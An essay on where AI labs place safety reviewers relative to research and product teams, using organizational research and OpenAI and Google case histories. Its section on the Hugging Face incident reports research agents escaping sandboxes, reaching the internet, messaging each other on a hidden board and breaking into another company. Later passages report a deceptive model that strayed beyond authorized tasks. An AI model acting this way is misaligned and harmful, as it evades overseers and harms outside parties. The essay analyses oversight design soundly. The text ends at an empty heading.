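# Where safety review sits when AI labs separate research from product

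## How research, product and safety review fit together

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its research organization invents and trains the models. Its product organization turns them into something customers use, such as a chatbot or a coding tool, and is responsible for sales. Safety reviewers, who sit somewhere between the two groups or above them, examine a technology's risks, and their findings inform the decision to use or release it. Labs keep changing where these reviewers belong in the organization. Telephone, chemical, drug and aircraft companies, NASA and the US military all faced much the same choice decades earlier, so there is a record of how different arrangements turned out.

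Safety review depends heavily on the handoff, the transfer of a technology and responsibility for it from one part of an organization to another. Reviewers need safety knowledge, which is what people know about how a technology can fail or do harm, whether or not it is written down. Much of this knowledge stays with the people on one side of the handoff. Reviewers also need some independence and authority. But their reporting line, the chain of managers who set their pay, priorities and promotion, may lead to someone who badly wants the release to go ahead, and only some reviewers have stop authority, the recognized power to delay or block a release.

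### Why firms separate research from product

The classic explanation comes from the management scholars Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch's 1967 article *Differentiation and Integration in Complex Organizations*. According to the podcast Talking About Organizations, they compared the sales, production and research departments of six industrial firms through questionnaires and interviews with senior executives. Every department deals with its own part of the outside world. Salespeople deal with the market, researchers with the state of the science, and production managers with the technical and economic limits on production.

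People who spend years on different problems come to think differently. Lawrence and Lorsch called this differentiation and measured it on four dimensions, which *Organization Design* (Hax and Majluf, 1979) lists as the goals managers pursue, how far ahead they look, how they deal with colleagues, and how formal the department's structure is. A researcher may chase one result for years in a group with few rules. A product manager has a quarterly sales target and customers who expect the service to work. If both work under the same rules and deadlines, one of them will probably do worse work. *Structural Differentiation and Ambidexterity* (Jansen and colleagues, 2009) makes the related point that separate units can help a firm maintain skills that place contradictory demands on it.

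Once departments are separated, they struggle to agree. Lawrence and Lorsch called the quality of collaboration among departments that have to work together "integration", and the firms that did best economically had both differentiation and integration. Hax and Majluf reproduce a comparison of the most successful firms in three industries. In plastics, where 35 percent of products were new, 22 percent of managers worked as "integrators", people whose job is to connect departments. In food, 15 percent of products were new and 17 percent of managers were integrators. The container industry had no new products and no integrators, and relied on rules, hierarchy, goal setting and direct contact. A frontier lab may replace its main product several times in a year, which puts it well beyond plastics on that scale.

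Lawrence and Lorsch measured economic performance, though, and a firm can coordinate its launches very well while missing a hazard. Integrators also tend to have little authority, and many safety reviewers are in the same position. Hax and Majluf observe that a temporary coordinating manager normally has no formal authority and works by persuasion, pressure or borrowed power, and that even a permanent one has far more responsibility than authority.

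### One model from training to release

This section uses OpenAI's model Astra as its example. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Internal deployment means that the lab's own staff use the model before, or without, public release.

During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what a model can access. Researchers train a model, measure what it can do, and compare the results with the company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). This published policy sets out which risks OpenAI tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI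 also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, the model could find previously unknown security holes and work out how to attack many well-defended systems through them, without step-by-step human direction. Under the framework, safety review of Astra therefore could not wait for a launch date. Later the same month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. That would put a checkpoint at a stage where the product organization plays little part.

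The lab's own employees get to use the model next. At this stage OpenAI tests the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors it closely. A model with Astra's skills could already do damage from inside the company's network, but outsiders easily overlook internal deployment because it involves no customers or public announcement.

Before release, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different functions, reads two reports described in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The Capabilities Report covers whether the model has crossed a threshold, and the Safeguards Report covers how the protections work and how well. The group judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision. Once customers have the model, the company shifts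 its attention to misuse and misalignment at scale, and some of the most useful knowledge from this stage helps with earlier ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the inputs to risk assessment.

A model like Astra therefore goes from researchers to the wider staff, and then to the public. OpenAI sets out separate safeguards for staff use and public use.

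### Where safety review can sit

Organizations have put their reviewers in five main places, and often in more than one at once.

Safety reviewers are closest to the technology when they work inside research. They can test half-finished versions, ask the person who built a component why it behaves oddly, and change the model itself instead of adding a filter. But they report to managers whose reputations depend on capable new models. They also see little of what customers do, and may have moved on to the next model by the time the current one causes problems.

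Reviewers inside the product organization see complaints, abuse and unplanned uses, and they can respond quickly by restricting or withdrawing a feature. But they receive the model when it is nearly finished, and their boss has a sales target. Hax and Majluf reproduce a comparison in which firms judge the head of a product division by profit, growth and return on investment, and the head of a specialty such as engineering by costs against a budget or standard. A reviewer in a product division therefore has to ask for a delay from a manager whose results it will hurt.

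A central corporate office is separate from both research and product. It can hold every product to one standard, and it may notice when two teams have the same problem. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a version of such an office and has the usual weaknesses, since its members depend on reports and the company's leadership can overrule them. A central office also tends to work through written rules, and Hax and Majluf cite the sociologist Alvin Gouldner's finding that employees treat the minimum required by a rule as all they need to do.

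Engineering organizations can also use a technical authority, a person or office outside the project that owns the technical requirements and any exceptions to them. A project manager who wants to skip a test must then persuade someone with no stake in the schedule. This arrangement needs engineers good enough to judge the request, who are expensive, and requirements that people trust. AI doesn't have enough such requirements. OpenAI aspires to produce safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, but concedes that the complexity emerging at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

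The last reviewing body is the board committee, whose directors can overrule a chief executive and do not depend on the company's managers for promotion. They are also the farthest from the evidence. A committee that meets a few times a year learns mostly what managers tell it, so it is a reasonable check on disputes that have already surfaced but is poorly placed to find dangers nobody has mentioned.

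OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a recent variant, a pilot in which four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate the company's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Embedded assessors can get closer to the evidence than ordinary auditors and have careers outside the lab, but the lab still controls what they see.

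### How safety knowledge gets lost at a handoff

Where safety review sits matters largely because knowledge doesn't move easily from one part of a company to another. Research on innovation and manufacturing gives several reasons for this.

People know more than they write down. In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, the economist Eric von Hippel (1994) draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that skilled people follow rules they are not aware of. Swimmers, for example, stay afloat partly because they never quite empty their lungs, but most don't know they do this. Von Hippel also cites the sociologist Harry Collins's interviews with scientists about copying a gravity-wave detector. One scientist said that the way a technician had glued the sensors, with a copy of the journal *Physical Review* on top as a weight, might be critical, and the builder might forget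 to mention it. Similarly, a tester at an AI lab might have a feel for the kind of request that makes a model misbehave, but never have thought to report it.

Von Hippel's concept covers more than unwritten know-how. He defines the "stickiness" of information as the extra expenditure needed to move it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. Stickiness depends on the receiver as much as on the information, so even a clear test report is sticky if nobody in the product organization has the background to read it. The economist David Teece, whose figures von Hippel cites, studied 26 international technology transfers and found that passing on know-how accounted for between 2 and 59 percent of total project costs, averaging 19 percent. These figures exclude the knowledge already in blueprints, specifications and equipment, and both sides cooperated fully in the projects.

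Information can also be sticky because there is too much of it and nobody knows in advance which part will matter. Von Hippel and Marcie Tyre followed 27 failures of machines that assembled circuit boards. The engineers who had designed the machines worked in a lab two or three hours' drive from the factory. To diagnose a fault, they visited the plant, watched the machine fail, ran tests, drove back to the lab to study the results, and often made the trip again. The work changed location about twice per problem on average, and as many as seven times. The engineers could easily have carried any single fact back to the lab, but they couldn't tell which facts they needed until they had stood next to the machine, and moving all the information at once would have meant moving practically the whole factory.

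This is awkward for any lab that treats a handoff as a single delivery of documents. Researchers' knowledge of how a model works and product teams' knowledge of how people use it are both hard to transfer, and a safety problem may need both. Von Hippel describes two ways to reduce the back-and-forth. A firm can spend money on "unsticking" information, by turning expertise into a form that others can use, and OpenAI's Capabilities and Safeguards Reports look like an attempt at this. Or it can divide the task so that each part draws on knowledge from only one place, which depends on choosing the right division. In von Hippel's example, one firm can design an aircraft's body and another its engine, but if one designs the front half of both and the other the back half, they will constantly need information from each other. A rule that research tests the model and product tests the application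 may be closer to the front-and-back split than it looks. OpenAI described Astra's hacking ability as what the model could do "with the right tools and access", and decisions about tools and access are partly product decisions.

*Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) linked difficulty in transferring practices within companies more strongly to the recipient's lack of relevant knowledge than to either unit's lack of motivation. Managers tend to blame motivation, saying that departments guard their turf or refuse ideas from elsewhere. Szulanski collected 271 questionnaires about 122 transfers of 38 practices inside eight companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. For each transfer, he sent one questionnaire to the unit that had the practice, one to the unit receiving it and one to a third party. He analyzed the responses with canonical correlation, which weights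 the possible barriers and the reported difficulties so that the two weighted totals correlate as strongly as possible. The correlation was 0.87. The barrier with the largest weight, about 0.53, was the recipient's lack of absorptive capacity, the prior knowledge a unit needs to recognize and use something new. Causal ambiguity, or uncertainty about why the practice works, had a weight of 0.34, and an arduous relationship between the two units, meaning a distant and laborious one, had a weight of 0.33. The recipient's lack of motivation had a weight of 0.18 and the source's 0.05.

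So a product team that ignores a warning from research may lack anyone who understands it, rather than being stubborn. Szulanski's result has limits, though. Missing answers cut the main analysis to 87 questionnaires, although the same three barriers came out on top when he reran it with 142. He notes that the design shows only correlation and that the sample missed most failed or abandoned transfers. His classification of an arduous relationship as a knowledge barrier is also debatable. The biggest difficulty in applying his result to safety is that he studied companies trying to spread practices that already worked and that they wanted to copy. A safety warning is often a reason to delay something people want to do, so motivation could easily matter more there.

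*Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (Carlile, 2004) distinguishes three increasingly complex boundaries between specialisms. At a syntactic boundary, the two sides share a vocabulary, so one can simply pass information to the other, such as a model's score of 60 percent on a test. At a semantic boundary, they use the same words for different things, so someone has to translate. "Safe" may mean to a researcher that the model cannot do something dangerous, and to a product manager that a filter catches people who ask for it. At a pragmatic boundary, the two sides have different interests, and new knowledge threatens work that one of them has already done. Someone then has to give something up, in a process Carlile calls transformation. A safety warning that arrives a week before launch meets a pragmatic boundary, and a clearer report will not resolve the conflict.

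All of this assumes that someone is trying to pass the knowledge on. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a further problem, which she called structural secrecy, in her study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The Field Guide, an online collection of research summaries, explains that an organization's structure can keep people from seeing the whole, because it divides labor, segments information, and creates gaps between work groups and between levels of the hierarchy. This can happen without anyone hiding anything. An engineer may report a doubt to a manager, who gives a shorter version to another manager, and the doubt can drop out even if everyone behaves properly. The person who should be asking then doesn't know there is anything to ask about, whereas with sticky information, a person wants to know something but finds it hard to learn.

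In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan challenged the reliance on punishment to control organizations. That approach assumes that people weigh the consequences and choose to break the rules, and it ignores how their position shapes what they notice and prefer. If she is right, penalties for concealing dangers will do little when no one person fully saw the danger. Moving the reviewers might do more, since it changes what they see, but moving them closer to one group is likely to take them further from another.

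### Four questions for each case

Four questions make it possible to compare organizations as outwardly different as an AI lab, a telephone monopoly and a submarine fleet.

1. Where did the reviewers sit? The answer includes their place on the organization chart and their reporting line, which do not always match.
2. What did they know? They may have had direct access to tests, failures and the people who built the technology, or only summaries that others prepared.
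3. Could they stop a release? A right to advise is different from stop authority, and stop authority that nobody has dared to use may amount to little more than advice.
4. Did they stay responsible after it? Some dangers show up only in use, and if the reviewers have moved on by then, someone else has to recognize the problem without having seen the original doubts.

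## OpenAI: safety teams moved into research, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI reorganized its safety work six times between May 2024 and July 2026, and it disputes a press report of a seventh change. Of the teams involved, Superalignment did long-term research, and AGI Readiness studied how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Mission Alignment promoted the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Safety Systems and Preparedness tested models and worked on their safeguards. Closing Mission Alignment probably had little direct effect on safety review, but a change to Preparedness could have a large one.

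### Six changes in just over two years

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it then had and aimed to finish the work within four years (Fortune, 2024). The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike said that disagreements had reached a breaking point and called for "cultural change" (The National, *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat*, 2024).

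Other people left more quietly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. He thought those who left had given up individually. This is one former employee's count, but even a smaller loss would have removed much unwritten safety knowledge from the company.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team disbanded in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, took over part of its work, according to Fortune (2024), but Brundage did not say where the other staff would go. Fortune noted that Brundage was not the first person at OpenAI to have trouble over research they wanted to publish. Researchers who work closely with the technology can still lack the freedom to publish, because their managers decide what outsiders get to read.

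In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had consolidated "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", the committee of company leaders that reviews risk reports. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired it. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stepped down as head of Preparedness to work on healthcare applications. The committee, whose members came from several parts of the company, now made the formal judgments about risk, while the teams continued to do the testing.

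By December 2025, OpenAI was advertising for a new head of Preparedness. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the role would sit within Safety Systems and involve work with the research, policy and product teams. The new head would develop threat models (accounts of how a capability could lead to harm), run evaluations and set risk thresholds. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the role in February 2026.

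OpenAI ended Mission Alignment that same month. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* overstates the connection between Mission Alignment and Superalignment by calling one the successor of the other. OpenAI created Mission Alignment to promote its mission, whereas Superalignment's job was to invent ways to control powerful models.

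OpenAI then moved its safety teams into research. According to news reports from March 2026, they were under the chief research officer, Mark Chen. In July, Chen told staff in a memo seen by Wired's Maxwell Zeff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and head of alignment. Her title became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain would take over as interim head and report to Glaese.

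Chen wrote in the memo that the merger was needed because OpenAI was training models much faster and had shortened its release cycles, so "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Chen also told Wired that safety needed an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. The same week, OpenAI confirmed that Greg Brockman would keep running the product teams and also take on go-to-market strategy. After the merger, safety review therefore had the same boss as model research and a different one from sales.

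Several experienced people left around this time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had been there less than a year. Agarwal left in July. So OpenAI lost the head of Safety Systems and the Safety Advisory Group's 2025 chair around the time it was reorganizing the teams under them. With these departures, even a well-designed reorganization would have been hard to carry out without losing knowledge.

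### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July (summarized in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. Scandinaro had moved to the narrower subject of AI systems that improve themselves.

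On August 18, an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. TNW conceded that it should have asked for comment before publishing, but pointed out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story and that nobody disputed the division by subject. The disagreement is mostly about whether specialists in separate subjects who report to the same person still form a team.

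Somebody has to consider the risks together. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how a model that combined hacking skill with the ability to work for a long time without direction might bypass sandboxes and monitoring. The company could then lose its ability to track every other risk. A cybersecurity specialist and a self-improvement specialist might each see only half of that problem. Jain and the Safety Advisory Group can still consider both halves together, but Jain also runs the rest of Safety Systems, and the group's members have other jobs.

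TNW also gives two reasons for splitting the work up. Warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten, and the people who write its assessments may be far from the people who build the models. TNW's claim that the decision now sits with senior people in the teams "shipping the product" is less convincing, because OpenAI's statement describes research leaders who report to the head of safety. They are much closer to model development than to sales.

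### How a test result becomes a decision

OpenAI's formal safety review process has changed less than its safety teams have. It has three levels, not counting the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI has shared with Microsoft.

The Safety Advisory Group is the first reviewer. Before any testing, it reviews and approves the threat models that determine what testers look for. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. After testing, the group can recommend approving the deployment, or ask for further evaluation or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

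OpenAI's leadership then makes the decision. It can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so the group has no stop authority of its own. OpenAI may also adjust the requirements the group applies if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that the risk landscape has changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

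The third level is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and its strongest power, halting a release, comes from agreements OpenAI made in 2025 with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI wanted to turn its business, then a company controlled by the nonprofit, into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general allowed this in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring. When the corporation's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

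The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk v. Altman trial that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". On many other occasions, the committee asked for more information or data before its final review, which also delayed the model. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back.

This is better evidence than a written power alone, and the informal delays may matter as much as the formal ones. But *Not For Private Gain* notes that the public does not know when or why the committee used its authority. OpenAI's managers may have accepted the delays without resistance because they respect the committee, or because it asked only for delays they could easily accept. Neither of the two requests shows what would happen if the committee wanted to stop a valuable release and the chief executive disagreed.

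The main criticism of the committee is that it may not have the people to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. Unless OpenAI has oversight staff it hasn't disclosed, the committee must depend on the managers it oversees to tell it what to worry about. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only director who sat on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's. The agreements call for a second such director within a year of the restructuring, which OpenAI completed in late October 2025. OpenAI had appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but they joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

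The scope of the committee's approval right is also unclear. It covers the corporation's actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets those words. Releasing a dangerous model surely counts, but restarting a suspended test, cutting safety staff or moving reviewers under a research executive might not.

OpenAI now has two safety frameworks, which give reviewers different amounts of support. The Preparedness Framework is the company's own policy. OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet its obligations under California law and the European Union's code of practice for AI, and it faces penalties under the California law if it doesn't follow that framework. Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. It omits the Preparedness Framework's rule that OpenAI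 must stop developing a model that reaches a Critical threshold, and it covers mainly externally deployed models. It also leaves outside testing optional and does not assign the Safety Advisory Group to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The criticism is mostly fair, but the newer document is broader in that it covers smaller harms. Its threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, far below the Preparedness Framework's. OpenAI says it will keep using the older framework where its practices go beyond the law. The practical problem for a reviewer is that the strongest rules about research and internal deployment are in the document with less legal force.

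OpenAI's legal department oversees a separate process for changing the Frontier Governance Framework. The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership can propose changes. The company presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee.

### How warnings travelled before the Hugging Face incident

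In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May one internal team noticed an agent (a model working through a task on its own) posting messages that other agents could read. The team also saw agents using the internet, which they should not have been able to access. Not For Private Gain, drawing on OpenAI's disclosures, recounts that on June 27 responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".

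On July 4, the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team blocked one route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials, and later rebuilt the service. The leaders of this response did not know that the agents had been communicating through an improvised message board, or why that communication mattered. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7.

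Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. An alert at OpenAI prompted an investigation on July 19, and the next day investigators linked the attack to OpenAI's own models. The company notified Hugging Face and made its involvement public on July 21. OpenAI has monitoring systems that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it acknowledged that these "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

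The May observation closely fits Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy. Some people at OpenAI knew about the messages, and nobody has suggested that they hid anything. But the people handling the July outage had no reason to ask whether agents had been messaging each other. They repaired what looked like a security fault, and the repair happened to wipe the message board.

The June 27 failure was of a different kind, because the responders had connected the activity to the evaluation and still judged that it could continue. A better reporting system would have brought their conclusion to more people, but would have corrected it only if one of those people saw the danger and had enough standing to object. That is a reason to bring in reviewers who understand how models behave and whose work does not depend on finishing the test.

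OpenAI already had an incident response plan for passing on warnings. The Frontier Governance Framework says that staff judge how serious a possible incident is and notify the appropriate teams, and it lists employee reports as one way of discovering incidents. The plan depends on somebody recognizing that an odd observation might be an incident. In May, an agent leaving a note for another agent could easily have looked like a curiosity.

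The public record does not show whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier problems, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose this. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation of the incident, which at least gives the directors a reason to ask what they should have heard in June.

Some experts also told Fortune (2026) that they doubted whether OpenAI had properly put in place the safeguards its own rules required. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6, its newest public model, as High for cybersecurity. That rating requires safeguards against misaligned behavior before the company's own staff use a model on a large scale. A different model, which OpenAI used only for research, mainly caused the incident, but GPT-5.6 agents were also involved.

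OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a second case from the same summer, which went better. During a limited internal trial of a model trained to work on long tasks, staff saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of its whole course of action, and then restored limited access. The people who saw the problem were using the model and could easily recognize bad behavior, and the news reached someone who could switch the model off. The May observers had a harder problem to interpret, which may explain more of the difference between the two cases than organizational structure does.

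### New rules and a shelved model

In early August, OpenAI slowed work on Astra after finding that the model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On August 18, it announced new safeguards and promised to update the Preparedness Framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company considered the original framework, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. Glaese said OpenAI now had requirements for safe development that varied with the level of risk. On August 26, OpenAI said it was setting stricter alignment requirements for every stage of a model's life and putting much more computing power into monitoring.

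Under the old framework, OpenAI would halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. The company did pause some training and testing, but it restarted its largest frontier training run on August 28 and rated Astra as Critical on September 1. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had still not updated the framework and was improvising its safeguards at the moment it needed them.

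Improvised safeguards can still be good, and OpenAI listed some serious measures, including isolated testing environments, restricted access to tools and networks, and stronger protection for the model itself. But improvising makes the reviewers' job harder. If a standard exists before a project starts, a reviewer can point to it and make the project's managers justify an exception. In August, OpenAI was still writing the standard while a powerful model was on hold. TNW noted that OpenAI had not said who decided to slow down, so it is unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders or the board committee deserves the credit.

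A clearer example came in September, about two months after safety had moved under a research executive. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a later model planned for October. Jain, the head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

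The August rules did not prevent another containment failure. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In June, by contrast, its responders had let the evaluation continue.

David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned around then. In an Atlantic essay published on October 3, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought the problem was the culture and not a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's complaint deserves some weight because he saw so many launches from the inside.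 It is also a problem for both sides of the argument about reporting lines, since people in a hurry can rush a review no matter whom the reviewers report to.

In November, OpenAI described more formal checks. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before it moves from staff use to release. It has also introduced safety cases, and says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI trains models in an environment without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. The company can also cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

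The review before staff use is probably the most important of these changes, because it gives reviewers a recognized moment to object while a model is still inside the company. The 35-second stop is useful in an emergency, but somebody still has to order it. A faster switch would have made no difference on June 27, because the responders had decided not to use one.

OpenAI's pilot with four outside assessors, which it described the same month, could help with that kind of judgment. The published protocols cover oversight, dispute resolution and when the assessors may publish. These provisions matter at least as much as the secure room and the interviews with employees. An assessor's right to publish a disagreement gives managers a reason to settle it first, and without that right even an assessor who can see everything has no more leverage than an employee.

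### Earlier involvement and independence

Chen's strongest argument for the merger is timing. A Critical model's safeguards should be in place during development, so a reviewer who first sees the model shortly before launch is too late. The model that drove the Hugging Face incident was never meant for release, so a final check on products might never have covered it. Reviewers who work with researchers can also learn things that nobody puts in a report, such as which odd results worried the people running a test.

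Critics of the merger, TNW reports, say that safety reviewers lose independence when they report to research, and that a team with its own reporting line is better placed to hold up a product. This loss of independence can matter even if nobody suppresses a warning. Suppose a safety reviewer wants another three weeks of tests and a research manager wants to start the next training run. If both work in Glaese's organization, Glaese can settle the dispute, perhaps quite sensibly, and the company's leaders may never hear of it, whereas people in separate organizations may have to take the dispute to those leaders.

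Much of the public argument concerns reviewers' independence from product, which the merger arguably protects because Brockman runs the product teams and Glaese does not. The merger also put the reviewers under an executive who is responsible for research, where the Hugging Face incident happened. The people who needed checking in that incident were running evaluations and training experiments, and nobody was trying to release the model responsible.

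The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Chen wants reviewers to have earlier access and a part in decisions, while the critics want them to have the power to say no. A company could provide both by placing reviewers in research teams and having someone outside research decide their pay and promotion. Chen would presumably reply that faster release cycles need quick coordination, and that one boss can settle questions faster than two. That is true, but Robinson complained about speed, and it may be worth taking a week to resolve a disagreement.

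The record so far doesn't settle the matter. The warnings of May and June came before the July merger, so the merger can't be blamed for the failure to act on them. That failure is some evidence that moving safety under the chief research officer in March hadn't solved the problem of access, although three months is a short trial. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is real evidence for Chen's view, because critics would have predicted that reviewers inside research would struggle to block a flagship model. But OpenAI shelved it in September, two months after a notorious incident, with state attorneys general investigating the company and a stock market listing ahead. Those conditions would have given almost any safety team more influence than usual.

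If safety stays inside research, the Safety and Security Committee becomes more important, because it is the only body with stop authority that does not answer to the company's managers. It could use that authority better with a few full-time staff to read test results and talk to the testers before anyone summarized the findings for the board. The outside assessors could do part of this job if they took their concerns straight to the committee.

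## Google: the responsibility team's moves into and out of DeepMind

In April 2024, Google moved some of its responsible AI staff into Google DeepMind, the division that builds its Gemini models, to bring them closer to the work. In August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving about 90 people who assess those models out of DeepMind and into Global Affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. OpenAI had put its safety teams under a research executive the same summer. Google usually calls this work "responsibility", a term that covers everyday problems with a chatbot's answers as well as catastrophic risks.

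### From two labs to one, 2023 to 2024

Until 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had two leading AI research groups. The Brain team belonged to Google Research, and DeepMind was a separate lab founded in London. In April 2023, the company merged them into Google DeepMind under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Google said the new unit would help it build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Fortune (2023) described the merger as an attempt to keep up in the AI race, and quoted Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, saying that it would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". After the merger, Hassabis ran most of the model building, while other divisions ran products such as Search. The responsible AI teams stayed in Google Research, which put them in a different organization from most of the people whose models they studied.

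A year later, Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the model builders still in Research would join DeepMind. Research's responsible AI teams would move too, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Product divisions would have a single point of access to the models for building on them. Pichai added that Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety team and was investing more in AI testing there. He expected these changes to clarify who was responsible at each stage and to improve feedback between models, products and users.

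Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* connects the memo to Google's recent pause of Gemini's image generation after it produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. Such a fault can come from how researchers trained the model or how a product team set it up, which is a decent argument for having reviewers in both places.

Earlier in 2024, Google had split up its responsible innovation team of about 30 people, whose founder, Jen Gennai, had just stopped leading it. According to Wired's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, 90 percent of the team went to Trust and Safety, which fights abuse of Google's services and was already part of Global Affairs. Global Affairs had therefore housed some of Google's reviewers for more than two years before the larger move in 2026.

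In *The AI opportunity*, Pichai (2024) announced another change that October. The team behind the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, would join DeepMind under Hassabis. Pichai's reasons were better feedback, faster deployment of new models in the app, and more efficient post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. He did not give safety as a reason. For this one product, models now passed from research to the product team within a single division. Reviewers in DeepMind could probably learn more about how customers used the models, but their chief executive now had a consumer product to launch as well as models to build.

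### New leadership in August 2026

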